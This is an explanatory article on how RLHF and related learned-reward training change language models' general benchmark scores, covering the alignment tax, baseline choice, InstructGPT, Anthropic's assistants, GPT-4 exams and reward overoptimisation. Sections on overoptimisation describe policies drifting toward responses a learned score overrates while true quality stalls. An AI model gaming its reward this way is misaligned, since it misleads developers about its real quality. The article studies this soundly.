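# How Reinforcement Learning from Learned Rewards Affects a Language Model's General Capabilities

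## What is reinforcement learning from a learned reward, and what counts as a side effect?

In reinforcement learning from a learned reward, a separate trained model scores a language model's responses, and training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the scoring model learns from people's judgements about which response is better. Developers use learned rewards for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or tone.

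The training also has side effects, which are changes in abilities that the score does not measure. For example, a model trained to be a more helpful assistant may get worse at answering questions about a passage of text, or better at writing code. Side effects are measured by comparing the model after training with the model before it. But a language model goes through several stages of training, and researchers disagree on which earlier stage to use for the comparison.

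### From raw text to a reward model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model gains broad knowledge but little tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with text about Florida's governor, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

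The later stages took their standard form with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its pretrained GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first of these stages, about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine outputs yield 36 comparisons.

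These comparisons trained the reward model. It began as the SFT model with the final layer removed, and it learned to output a single number for a prompt and a response. For each pair of responses, Ouyang and colleagues used this loss:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x, y^{+}) - r_\theta(x, y^{-})$$

Here x is a prompt, y⁺ is the response the contractor preferred and y⁻ is the one they ranked lower. The reward model's score is r_θ(x, y), where θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and Δ is the score of y⁺ minus the score of y⁻. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts Δ into a probability that the contractor prefers y⁺. Training minimises the average of ℓ over the pairs in each ranking and over all the rankings.

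Suppose the preferred response scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss for that pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the model would give the contractor's choice a probability of only 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Adding ten to both scores would not change the loss, so their absolute level is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted it so that the contractors' own example responses had an average score of zero.

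The resulting reward model is a rough guide to what people like. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' rankings, and the models predicted 72.4% of those contractors' preferences and 69.6% of other contractors' preferences. Both figures are close to the contractors' rate of agreement with each other, about 73%.

### Optimising against the score

Reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model. That exact saved model is the pre-RL checkpoint, and the copy that goes on changing is the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends there. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy in small steps to increase this quantity:

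$$E_{(x,\,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

π_φ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with parameters φ, gives response y to prompt x, and π^SFT(y | x) is the probability under the SFT model. E stands for an average, here over training prompts and over responses that the current policy itself writes, which makes the training "on-policy". The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a charge for moving away from the SFT model, and β sets its price. If the policy has made a response four times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the response loses about 0.14 from its score.

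Averaged over the policy's responses, that logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit reward overoptimisation, in which the learned score goes on rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. (Their preferred version of InstructGPT has a further term, which rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well.)

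Neither term in the objective refers to arithmetic or reading comprehension. The penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model on the training prompts, but it does not directly limit changes in behaviour on other kinds of prompts. Those changes depend on how the parameter changes happen to carry over.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

Learned rewards include reward models fitted to human preferences and AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare responses. A rubric grader is an AI judge that uses a written list of criteria, often specific to the prompt. In each case a trained model produces the score, so the score can be wrong, and a policy under training can drift towards responses that score too highly.

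A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check instead, such as matching a known answer or passing a set of software tests. The two differ in how the score is produced, so a task that a computer can check may still be given a learned reward. For example, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, took Python functions that came with tests, ran model-written versions against the tests, and trained a preference model to score the passing versions above the failing ones. The preference model made mistakes, as one would expect of a learned reward, and choosing its top-scored function from a larger pool did not always improve the odds of getting correct code.

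Recent pipelines mix these rewards. Lambert describes post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, as a many-stage process built from SFT, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards are the newest of the three. Lambert traces the standard recipes from InstructGPT to Tülu 3, which introduced verifiable rewards to instruction-following models, and DeepSeek R1, which scaled them up for reasoning. This mixing makes the side effects of a learned reward hard to isolate, because the difference between a released model and its pretrained base reflects every stage, and the learned reward may account for a little of it or a lot.

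Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of preference data with no separate reward model. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, give a loss that comes, for each pair, to

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x, y^{+}) - s(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad s(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

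where π_θ is now the policy and π_ref the model from which preference training starts. This is the reward-model loss again, with s, which equals β log(π_θ/π_ref), standing where the reward model's score used to be. The substitution works because the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution: a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, that equation expresses the reward as β times the log ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. So the policy can serve as its own implicit reward model, and developers can fit it to the comparisons directly.

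This form of DPO learns from a fixed set of responses and never samples from the current policy, so its side effects are relevant evidence about RLHF but may not carry over to on-policy training.

### Three measurements

"Performance" can refer to at least three measurements of this kind of training run. The training reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. The in-distribution gain is the improvement on held-out prompts of the kind used in training, judged by the criterion that the training was meant to improve. General benchmark scores measure knowledge or skills that the reinforcement learning did not target.

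OpenAI measured all three separately for InstructGPT. It used the reward model for the first, contractors' comparisons of outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training for the second, and public datasets for the third. Kim and colleagues, who use DPO, define the in-distribution gain differently, as the increase in the share of held-out pairs where the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This takes little compute but doesn't evaluate any text the model generates, so a gain on their measure is not equivalent to a gain on OpenAI's.

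In the RLHF experiments of *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the learned reward rose over a training run while performance on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily. Common-sense performance rose and then fell, so whether the side effect counted as a gain or a loss would depend on when training stopped.

Seven general benchmarks come up repeatedly in this field:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
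- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer by searching the web.
- DROP: questions about a passage that require counting, sorting or arithmetic.
- SQuAD: questions about a Wikipedia passage, with the answer to be found in the text; its second version adds questions the passage cannot answer.
- HellaSwag: a common-sense test of picking the most sensible continuation of a described event.
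- AIME: a US high-school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- IFEval: instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

Whether one of these benchmarks measures a "general" capability depends on what the model was trained to do. AIME measures a side effect if the model was trained only on conversational preferences, but it is close to the target if the model was trained with verifiable rewards on competition mathematics.

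### The alignment tax

A harmful side effect is usually called an alignment tax, meaning a loss on general benchmarks caused by training a model to behave as wanted. The phrase is older than RLHF on chatbots and at first had a broader meaning. Wiktionary's entry for the term traces it to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on the alignment tax lists as further reading a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI would add significantly to development time. Commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah defined the tax as "extra technical cost for safety", with no reference to benchmarks.

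Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, later divided alignment taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Development taxes are the effort and money that alignment takes, and time-to-deployment taxes are the delay. A performance tax is a drop in capability compared with an unaligned baseline, and most experimental papers now use the term in this sense. Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax in extra computation. If the aligned model has to generate two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline's performance, the tax is 100%. The worry is that customers who care about the lost capability have a reason to pick the less aligned model.

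Even when "tax" means lost performance, papers measure it from different starting points. Ouyang and colleagues report InstructGPT's losses on SQuAD, DROP and other datasets relative to GPT-3, the pretrained model, although their KL penalty penalizes divergence from the SFT model. Some of these losses could therefore have arisen during SFT, before any reward model was involved. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) applies the term to losses from post-training in general. Chen and Jumelet do the same in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), where they subtract the post-trained model's accuracy on grammar tests from the base model's.

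Other papers use a later model as the baseline. Kim and colleagues subtract the final model's average benchmark score from that of π_ref, the model that preference training starts from. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports "capability forgetting" relative to the SFT model. After SFT the model gave its name as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself an AI assistant and sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that programs read. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a baseline in their definition that does not match their experiments. They define the tax against the pretrained model, but they apply SFT and DPO to "Instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama, which had already been through post-training.

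The choice of baseline can reverse the finding. If a hypothetical model scores 60 after pretraining, 66 after SFT and 63 after reinforcement learning, its final score is three points above the pretrained model's but three points below the pre-RL checkpoint's. Only the comparison with the pre-RL checkpoint isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

Capabilities sometimes improve, and Leike counts these gains as negative taxes. Askell and colleagues headed their results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They compared each code-trained model with and without a long prompt of example conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. This comparison involved no reinforcement learning. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better.

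The measured effect of post-training also depends on how the model is tested. Chen and Jumelet tested the base and post-trained versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on pairs of sentences in 101 languages, one grammatical and one not. Post-training lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when they scored the model by which sentence it assigned the higher probability. When they asked the model directly which sentence was correct, post-training raised accuracy by 2.8 points, to 57%, which is not far above guessing.

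## What happened to general benchmarks in the first models trained this way?

Three early studies compared benchmark scores before and after RLHF, and their results look contradictory. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) scored much lower on reading comprehension and translation. Anthropic's large assistant models from the same year improved on most tests, while the small ones got worse. GPT-4, released in 2023, had almost the same average score on a set of exams before and after. All three studies used a reward learned from human preferences, so the type of reward can't explain the difference. But they used different kinds of starting model, different baselines and different tests.

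### InstructGPT

On prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time (±3 points). When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, contractors still chose InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3.

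Many benchmark scores fell, though. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models with zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples (except the TruthfulQA prompt, which includes six sample questions and answers). Plain PPO is the model that OpenAI trained only on the reward model's score and the KL penalty. The 85% figure is for the final InstructGPT, which OpenAI also continued to train on pretraining text, but Ouyang and colleagues found that this addition made little difference to contractors' preferences.

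| Test | Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | Plain PPO | PPO minus GPT-3 | PPO minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | −20.6 | −14.0 |
| French to English | BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | −14.8 | −12.7 |
| DROP | F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | −14.5 | −2.7 |
| QuAC | F1 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | −8.0 | −10.7 |
| HellaSwag | % correct | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | −3.8 | −1.0 |
| RTE | % correct | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | +14.1 | +13.4 |
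| TruthfulQA | % true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +50.1 | +48.1 |

(The differences come from the unrounded scores.)

The three reading tests, SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC (a conversation of questions about one passage), use F1, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a reference answer. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then

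$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One DROP question gives population figures for a city and asks which age group had the second most people. The expected answer is "25 to 44", and that exact reply scores 100. "It was people aged 25 to 44" is just as correct, but only three of its seven words match, so P is 3/7, R is 1 and the score is 60. A model that has learned to answer in full sentences can therefore lose points on these tests even if it understands the passages as well as before. BLEU, the translation measure, similarly depends on short runs of words shared with a reference translation.

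On DROP, the size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. Plain PPO scored 14.5 points below GPT-3 but only 2.7 points below the SFT model. About four-fifths of the loss was already present in the SFT model, which had never trained against a reward. The SFT model accounts for only about a third of the fall on SQuADv2 and a seventh of the fall on French translation. On QuAC, it beat GPT-3 by 2.7 points, so comparing PPO with GPT-3 understates the drop from the SFT model to PPO.

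The SFT scores in the table come from a different model than the one OpenAI used to start reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the SFT model in the table for 16 passes through the contractors' example responses. It trained the starting model for PPO for only two passes and mixed in 10% pretraining data, because this helped the later reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues give no benchmark scores for that starting model. Because it was trained less on contractors' responses and more on ordinary text, it may well have stayed closer to GPT-3 on DROP. If so, reinforcement learning lowered the DROP score by more than 2.7 points.

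Some scores rose, as on RTE, where the model must judge whether a conclusion follows from a short passage. For example, one passage describes the maglev train system as technically ready for commercial use, and the model must decide whether it follows that maglev is in commercial use. GPT-3 scored 56.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while plain PPO scored 70.4%, or 39 more correct answers out of 277. Nearly all of that gain came between the SFT model and PPO. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 52.7% to 48.0%.

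TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The share of answers that were both true and informative tripled, according to an automatic grader. Human raters also saw an improvement, but Ouyang and colleagues describe it as "small but significant", so the automatic grader may have overstated the gain. The gain also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt had no sample questions and included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the share rose only from 22.6% to 38.2%. TruthfulQA is also close to what the models were trained to do, since OpenAI had told its contractors to consider truthfulness when judging responses.

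The mix of customers' prompts helps explain why people preferred a model with lower reading scores. About 57% of the prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while only about 18% were for classification and question answering. OpenAI also tried the reverse, fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public benchmark-style tasks. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

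A small example in French suggests that a model can get better at following instructions while doing worse on a benchmark. Over 96% of OpenAI's training data was in English. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments, while the final InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Yet InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 at translating French. Ouyang and colleagues chose the frog prompt to showcase the behaviour, and they note that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages.

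### Anthropic's seven model sizes

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers trained a preference model on both sets of choices to score helpful responses high and harmful ones low, and used its score as the reward.

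The team then tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag and five other datasets: Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage), OpenBookQA and the easy and hard parts of ARC (school science), and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The small models lost accuracy on a wide variety of tests. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models improved with zero-shot prompts and stayed about level with few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models. They also warned that researchers who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones.

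TriviaQA was the only test where RLHF did not help the large models, and the paper does not explain why. It is the only question-answering set of the seven where the model has to come up with the answer instead of choosing from a list. The scoring accepts a range of answers, some of them strange. For example, both "My Fair Lady" and "Enry Iggins" count as correct for the musical that features the song "The Street Where You Live".

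Bai and colleagues published these results as graphs without a table of scores, so the size of their gains is hard to compare with InstructGPT's losses. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they compared the RLHF models with plain pretrained models, but reinforcement learning started from models that had already gone through a step called context distillation.

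Askell and colleagues had devised this technique the year before. Their long prompt of example conversations made a model behave like an assistant, but it used up memory and computing time on every request. So they trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it had made with it. The training minimised this loss:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

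C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p_0 is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The loss is zero when p_θ without the prompt gives every continuation the same probability as p_0 does with the prompt.

Context distillation is meant to make a model behave as if it had just read the prompt, which differs from fine-tuning on the prompt as ordinary training text. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 straight away, though it picks up the pattern once a count has begun.

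For the 2022 study, Bai and colleagues recorded a 52-billion-parameter model's predictions when given the prompt, then trained models of every size to match them. The small models were therefore learning from a much larger one before reinforcement learning began, so any gain or loss against the plain pretrained models combines the effects of distillation and RLHF. Of the seven tests, only Lambada has a separate measurement of distillation's effect. Askell and colleagues had found a small loss at all sizes, so the large models' later improvement on Lambada probably didn't come from distillation.

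A separate coding experiment had a better baseline. Bai and colleagues took models they had fine-tuned on Python code and ran the usual RLHF on them, with conversations that contained almost no code. They then tested the models on HumanEval, which gives a model the first line and description of a Python function and runs tests on the body it writes. The result again depended on size, with RLHF lowering the scores of smaller models and raising those of larger ones. Bai and colleagues left out the 3-billion-parameter model because they had trouble keeping its reinforcement learning stable.

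RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, which could help when the model has one attempt and hurt when it has many. Bai and colleagues therefore tried ten combinations of sampling settings and chose the best for each model at each number of attempts, from 1 to 100. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model outperformed the original code model at every number of attempts. But the gains were modest, and the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when it was simply given a prompt with a few example conversations. When the prompt contained buggy code, the RLHF models had no advantage over the models they started from.

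### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pretrained model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average score. SAT Math fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. GRE Quantitative rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The typical change was 5.5 points, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

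They could mean that RLHF improved some skills and damaged others, but most of the exams are too short to show it. SAT Math has 58 questions, so its 5-point fall is three questions. GRE Quantitative has 40, and its 10-point rise is four. A rough standard error for the difference between two scores on an exam of n questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares correct before and after. For GRE Quantitative this gives about 11 points, slightly more than the observed rise. For SAT Math it gives about 6 points. None of the 28 exams moved by as much as two standard errors. The formula treats the two runs as independent, which probably overstates the noise, because both models answered the same questions and would tend to find the same ones hard. So some of the movements may be real, but one run per exam doesn't reveal which.

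The score on MKSAP, the longest exam with 1,080 medical questions, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, or about 35 questions. This drop, roughly 1.75 standard errors, is the hardest change to attribute to chance. OpenAI's average gives MKSAP the same weight as AMC 12, a mathematics competition with 25 questions. Weighting every question equally would turn the average's 0.3-point gain into a loss of about 0.2 points, but the change is small either way.

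The GPT-4 comparison covers only multiple-choice questions. Each prompt included several solved problems with written explanations, then asked the model to explain its own answer before choosing a letter, which gave the pretrained model plenty of guidance. OpenAI left out free-response questions because its sampling method probably favours a model trained to follow instructions. It also ran the standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and DROP, on the pretrained model alone, so there is no before-and-after score for GPT-4 on DROP, the reading test where InstructGPT had lost 14.5 points.

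### Why the studies seem to disagree

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistants | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Seven sizes, 13 million to 52 billion | Undisclosed |
| Model before reinforcement learning | Briefly fine-tuned on human examples, with some pretraining text | Context-distilled | Undisclosed |
| Baselines in the published results | GPT-3 and a separate SFT model | Plain pretrained model (code model for coding) | Pretrained model |
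| Prompts | Zero-shot and few-shot | Zero-shot and few-shot | Few-shot with explanations |
| Tests | Reading, translation, common sense, classification, summarising | Knowledge, science, common sense, trivia, coding | Multiple-choice exams |
| Result for the largest model | Large losses, some gains | Zero-shot gains, level few-shot | Level on average |

Bai and colleagues did test the effect of model size, and in their models it determined whether scores rose or fell. But size can't explain why the studies disagree, because the largest InstructGPT model had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model and its scores fell more. Within InstructGPT, the trend was even reversed on some tests, with larger models losing more. On SQuADv2, plain PPO scored 6.6 points below GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 below at 6 billion and 20.6 below at 175 billion. On DROP, the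 deficits were 3.0, 7.6 and 14.5 points.

Larger models started with higher SQuADv2 scores and lost more in training. GPT-3's score rose with size from 52 to 64, while the three PPO models all scored between 43 and 48, so the training removed the advantage of being large. The comparison with the SFT models is similar, with PPO 8.5 points ahead at the smallest size and 14.0 points behind at the largest.

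The reason size helped at Anthropic is uncertain. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less when they learn something new, and cite earlier research on other kinds of training. They also point out that almost all of their preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write quite different responses, which the preference model may have scored inaccurately. They didn't test this by collecting preference data from small models. The larger models also trained more stably, and the team gave them more reinforcement learning.

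There is some direct evidence that prompt format affects these comparisons, because Bai and colleagues tested the same models with and without worked examples. The large RLHF models outperformed the pretrained models only when the prompts had no examples. RLHF probably made the models better at working out how to answer a question without examples, and the examples gave the pretrained models the same information. OpenAI's exam comparison is consistent with this, since its prompts contained many examples and the average score didn't change. On this evidence, the Anthropic and GPT-4 results agree quite well. InstructGPT's results still differ, because its few-shot scores on SQuADv2, DROP and translation were also well below GPT-3's.

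Question format also affects scores. Bai and colleagues found that listing the options explicitly, as Anthropic's multiple-choice prompts did, helped large models and hurt small ones. They thought this made the improvement with size look more sudden than it really was. Askell and colleagues had found earlier that formatting changed Lambada scores much more than their assistant prompt did.

RLHF may mostly harm written answers, or at least their scores, but none of the three studies tested this by giving its models the same questions in both written and multiple-choice form. InstructGPT's biggest losses came on tests where the model writes its own answer and a program compares it with a reference. TriviaQA, the test where Anthropic's large models failed to improve, also requires a written answer. Most of Anthropic's tests and all of the GPT-4 exams in the comparison were multiple-choice. But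 InstructGPT's scores for summarising news articles, which also measure overlap with a reference, rose slightly. And scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test that both InstructGPT and Anthropic used, fell by 3.8 points for plain PPO at 175 billion parameters but rose for Anthropic's large models.

OpenAI showed that its training recipe caused much of the damage, since mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered many of the lost points. The effects of other differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's recipes are harder to judge. Anthropic had no stage in which its models imitated contractors' responses, although its context distillation used example conversations written by researchers. On DROP, most of InstructGPT's loss had already appeared in a model trained only through such an imitation stage. That stage doesn't explain most of the loss on SQuADv2 or translation,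 which came later.

The reward models also differed in size. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters for every policy, while Anthropic's went up to 52 billion. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models gave more reliable scores as training went on, but they didn't test whether this protected general benchmarks. A stronger KL penalty doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

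Of these comparisons, only Anthropic's coding experiment has a published baseline that is the model reinforcement learning started from. For InstructGPT and Anthropic's other tests, the papers don't include the starting model's benchmark scores. For GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed neither the starting model nor the training method, so the 0.3-point difference covers everything that happened after pretraining. A loss from one stage could have been offset by a gain from another.

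## Does pushing the reward higher cost more general ability?

Training longer or with a weaker KL penalty usually raises the learned reward, so developers deciding how far to train need to know what else changes as the reward rises. Two different curves describe these changes, and people often confuse them.

One curve plots the true quality of the model's answers on the training task against the amount of optimisation. It shows whether the answers keep improving as their reward scores go up. The other curve plots scores on general benchmarks, which test abilities such as reading and translation, against the same quantity. Either curve can fall while the other rises.

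### Quality on the training task

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the first curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used the score from a large reward model, the "gold" reward, in place of human judgements, which would have been expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation. The large model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

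They tried two ways of optimising. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the researchers measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

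R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β are positive and differ by method and proxy. A larger β means the gains shrink sooner.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β − β log d, which gives

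$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^{*}) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Here the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be accurate for the first steps of training.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1, where d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n−1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses. Choosing from 32 gives a gain of 0.956, and choosing from 1,000 gives 0.954. Generating 1,000 responses takes about 30 times as much compute as generating 32 and yields higher proxy scores, but the chosen answers are no better.

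For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8.0 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

A developer who watched only the proxy score could train well past the peak without noticing.

Best-of-n sampling also shows why this curve is weak evidence about general ability. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model's knowledge is the same whether n is 32 or 1,000, but the quality of the chosen answers can still fall as n grows.

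### Anthropic's split test

Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem using real human preferences. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained policies against one preference model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model that supplied the reward gave higher average scores than the other. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

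This test can miss errors that both preference models share. If crowdworkers tended to prefer confident answers even when those answers were wrong, both halves of the data would contain that bias, and both models would score such answers too highly. True quality could therefore have stopped rising before 150,000 samples. The disagreement between the two models' scores after that point also doesn't prove that quality was falling, because both scores can rise at different speeds.

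In the early phase of every run, the gain in preference score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. A short calculation shows why this is plausible. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(tr), where r is the reward and t is one divided by the penalty coefficient. If v is the variance of the reward across the starting policy's responses, then for small t

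$$\text{gain} \approx t v, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} t^{2} v, \qquad \text{so} \quad \text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2v}\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Doubling the reward gain requires four times the KL divergence. With a reward variance of 1, for example, a gain of 1 requires a divergence of 0.5, and a gain of 2 requires a divergence of 2. This relation applies to the learned reward on the training prompts. Whether KL divergence also predicts forgetting on other tasks is a separate question.

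### Benchmark scores during a training run

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* measured the second curve. The researchers chose OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, because it took little compute to train and its pretraining data was public. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, to produce the pre-RL checkpoint. They then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and compared later checkpoints with the pre-RL one.

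The main runs used rejection sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO. In each of ten rounds, the language model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The researchers then fine-tuned the language model on only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and the fine-tuned model wrote the responses for the next round. Neither of Gao and colleagues' formulas strictly applies to this procedure, because it selects responses as best-of-n does but also changes the model after every round.

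The researchers tested reading comprehension with SQuAD and DROP, and translation with French-to-English sentences. They measured "common sense" by averaging scores on both parts of ARC, on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, and on RACE, a set of English exam questions about passages.

The paper's appendix plots the steady falls in translation and reading, and the rise and fall in common-sense accuracy, but gives no table of values, so the figures here are approximate readings from the axes. On a reward axis running from 5 to 6.75, translation scores lie between roughly 5 and 30 BLEU points, reading scores between roughly 11 and 17 F1 points, and common-sense accuracy between about 53.8% and 54.8%. The model therefore lost most of its measured translation performance, while its common-sense accuracy moved by only about one percentage point. A rise and fall that small, especially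 across a handful of checkpoints, is much weaker evidence of a change in ability than the drop in translation.

The model's average on its two reading tests also started low, at about 17, well below the largest GPT-3's score on either SQuADv2 or DROP. The steady decline may not occur in larger models, since Anthropic's large models improved on most tests after RLHF.

The horizontal axis in these plots is the learned reward that the training was maximising. The model lost translation and reading performance during the last increases in reward, and it's unclear whether its answers got any better, because the researchers didn't track a separate measure of quality along the main run.

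How high the reward gets also depends on the algorithm. With PPO, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. The researchers saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. Collapsed models suddenly refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence, and their reward dropped sharply. Collapse is therefore easier to notice than overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising.

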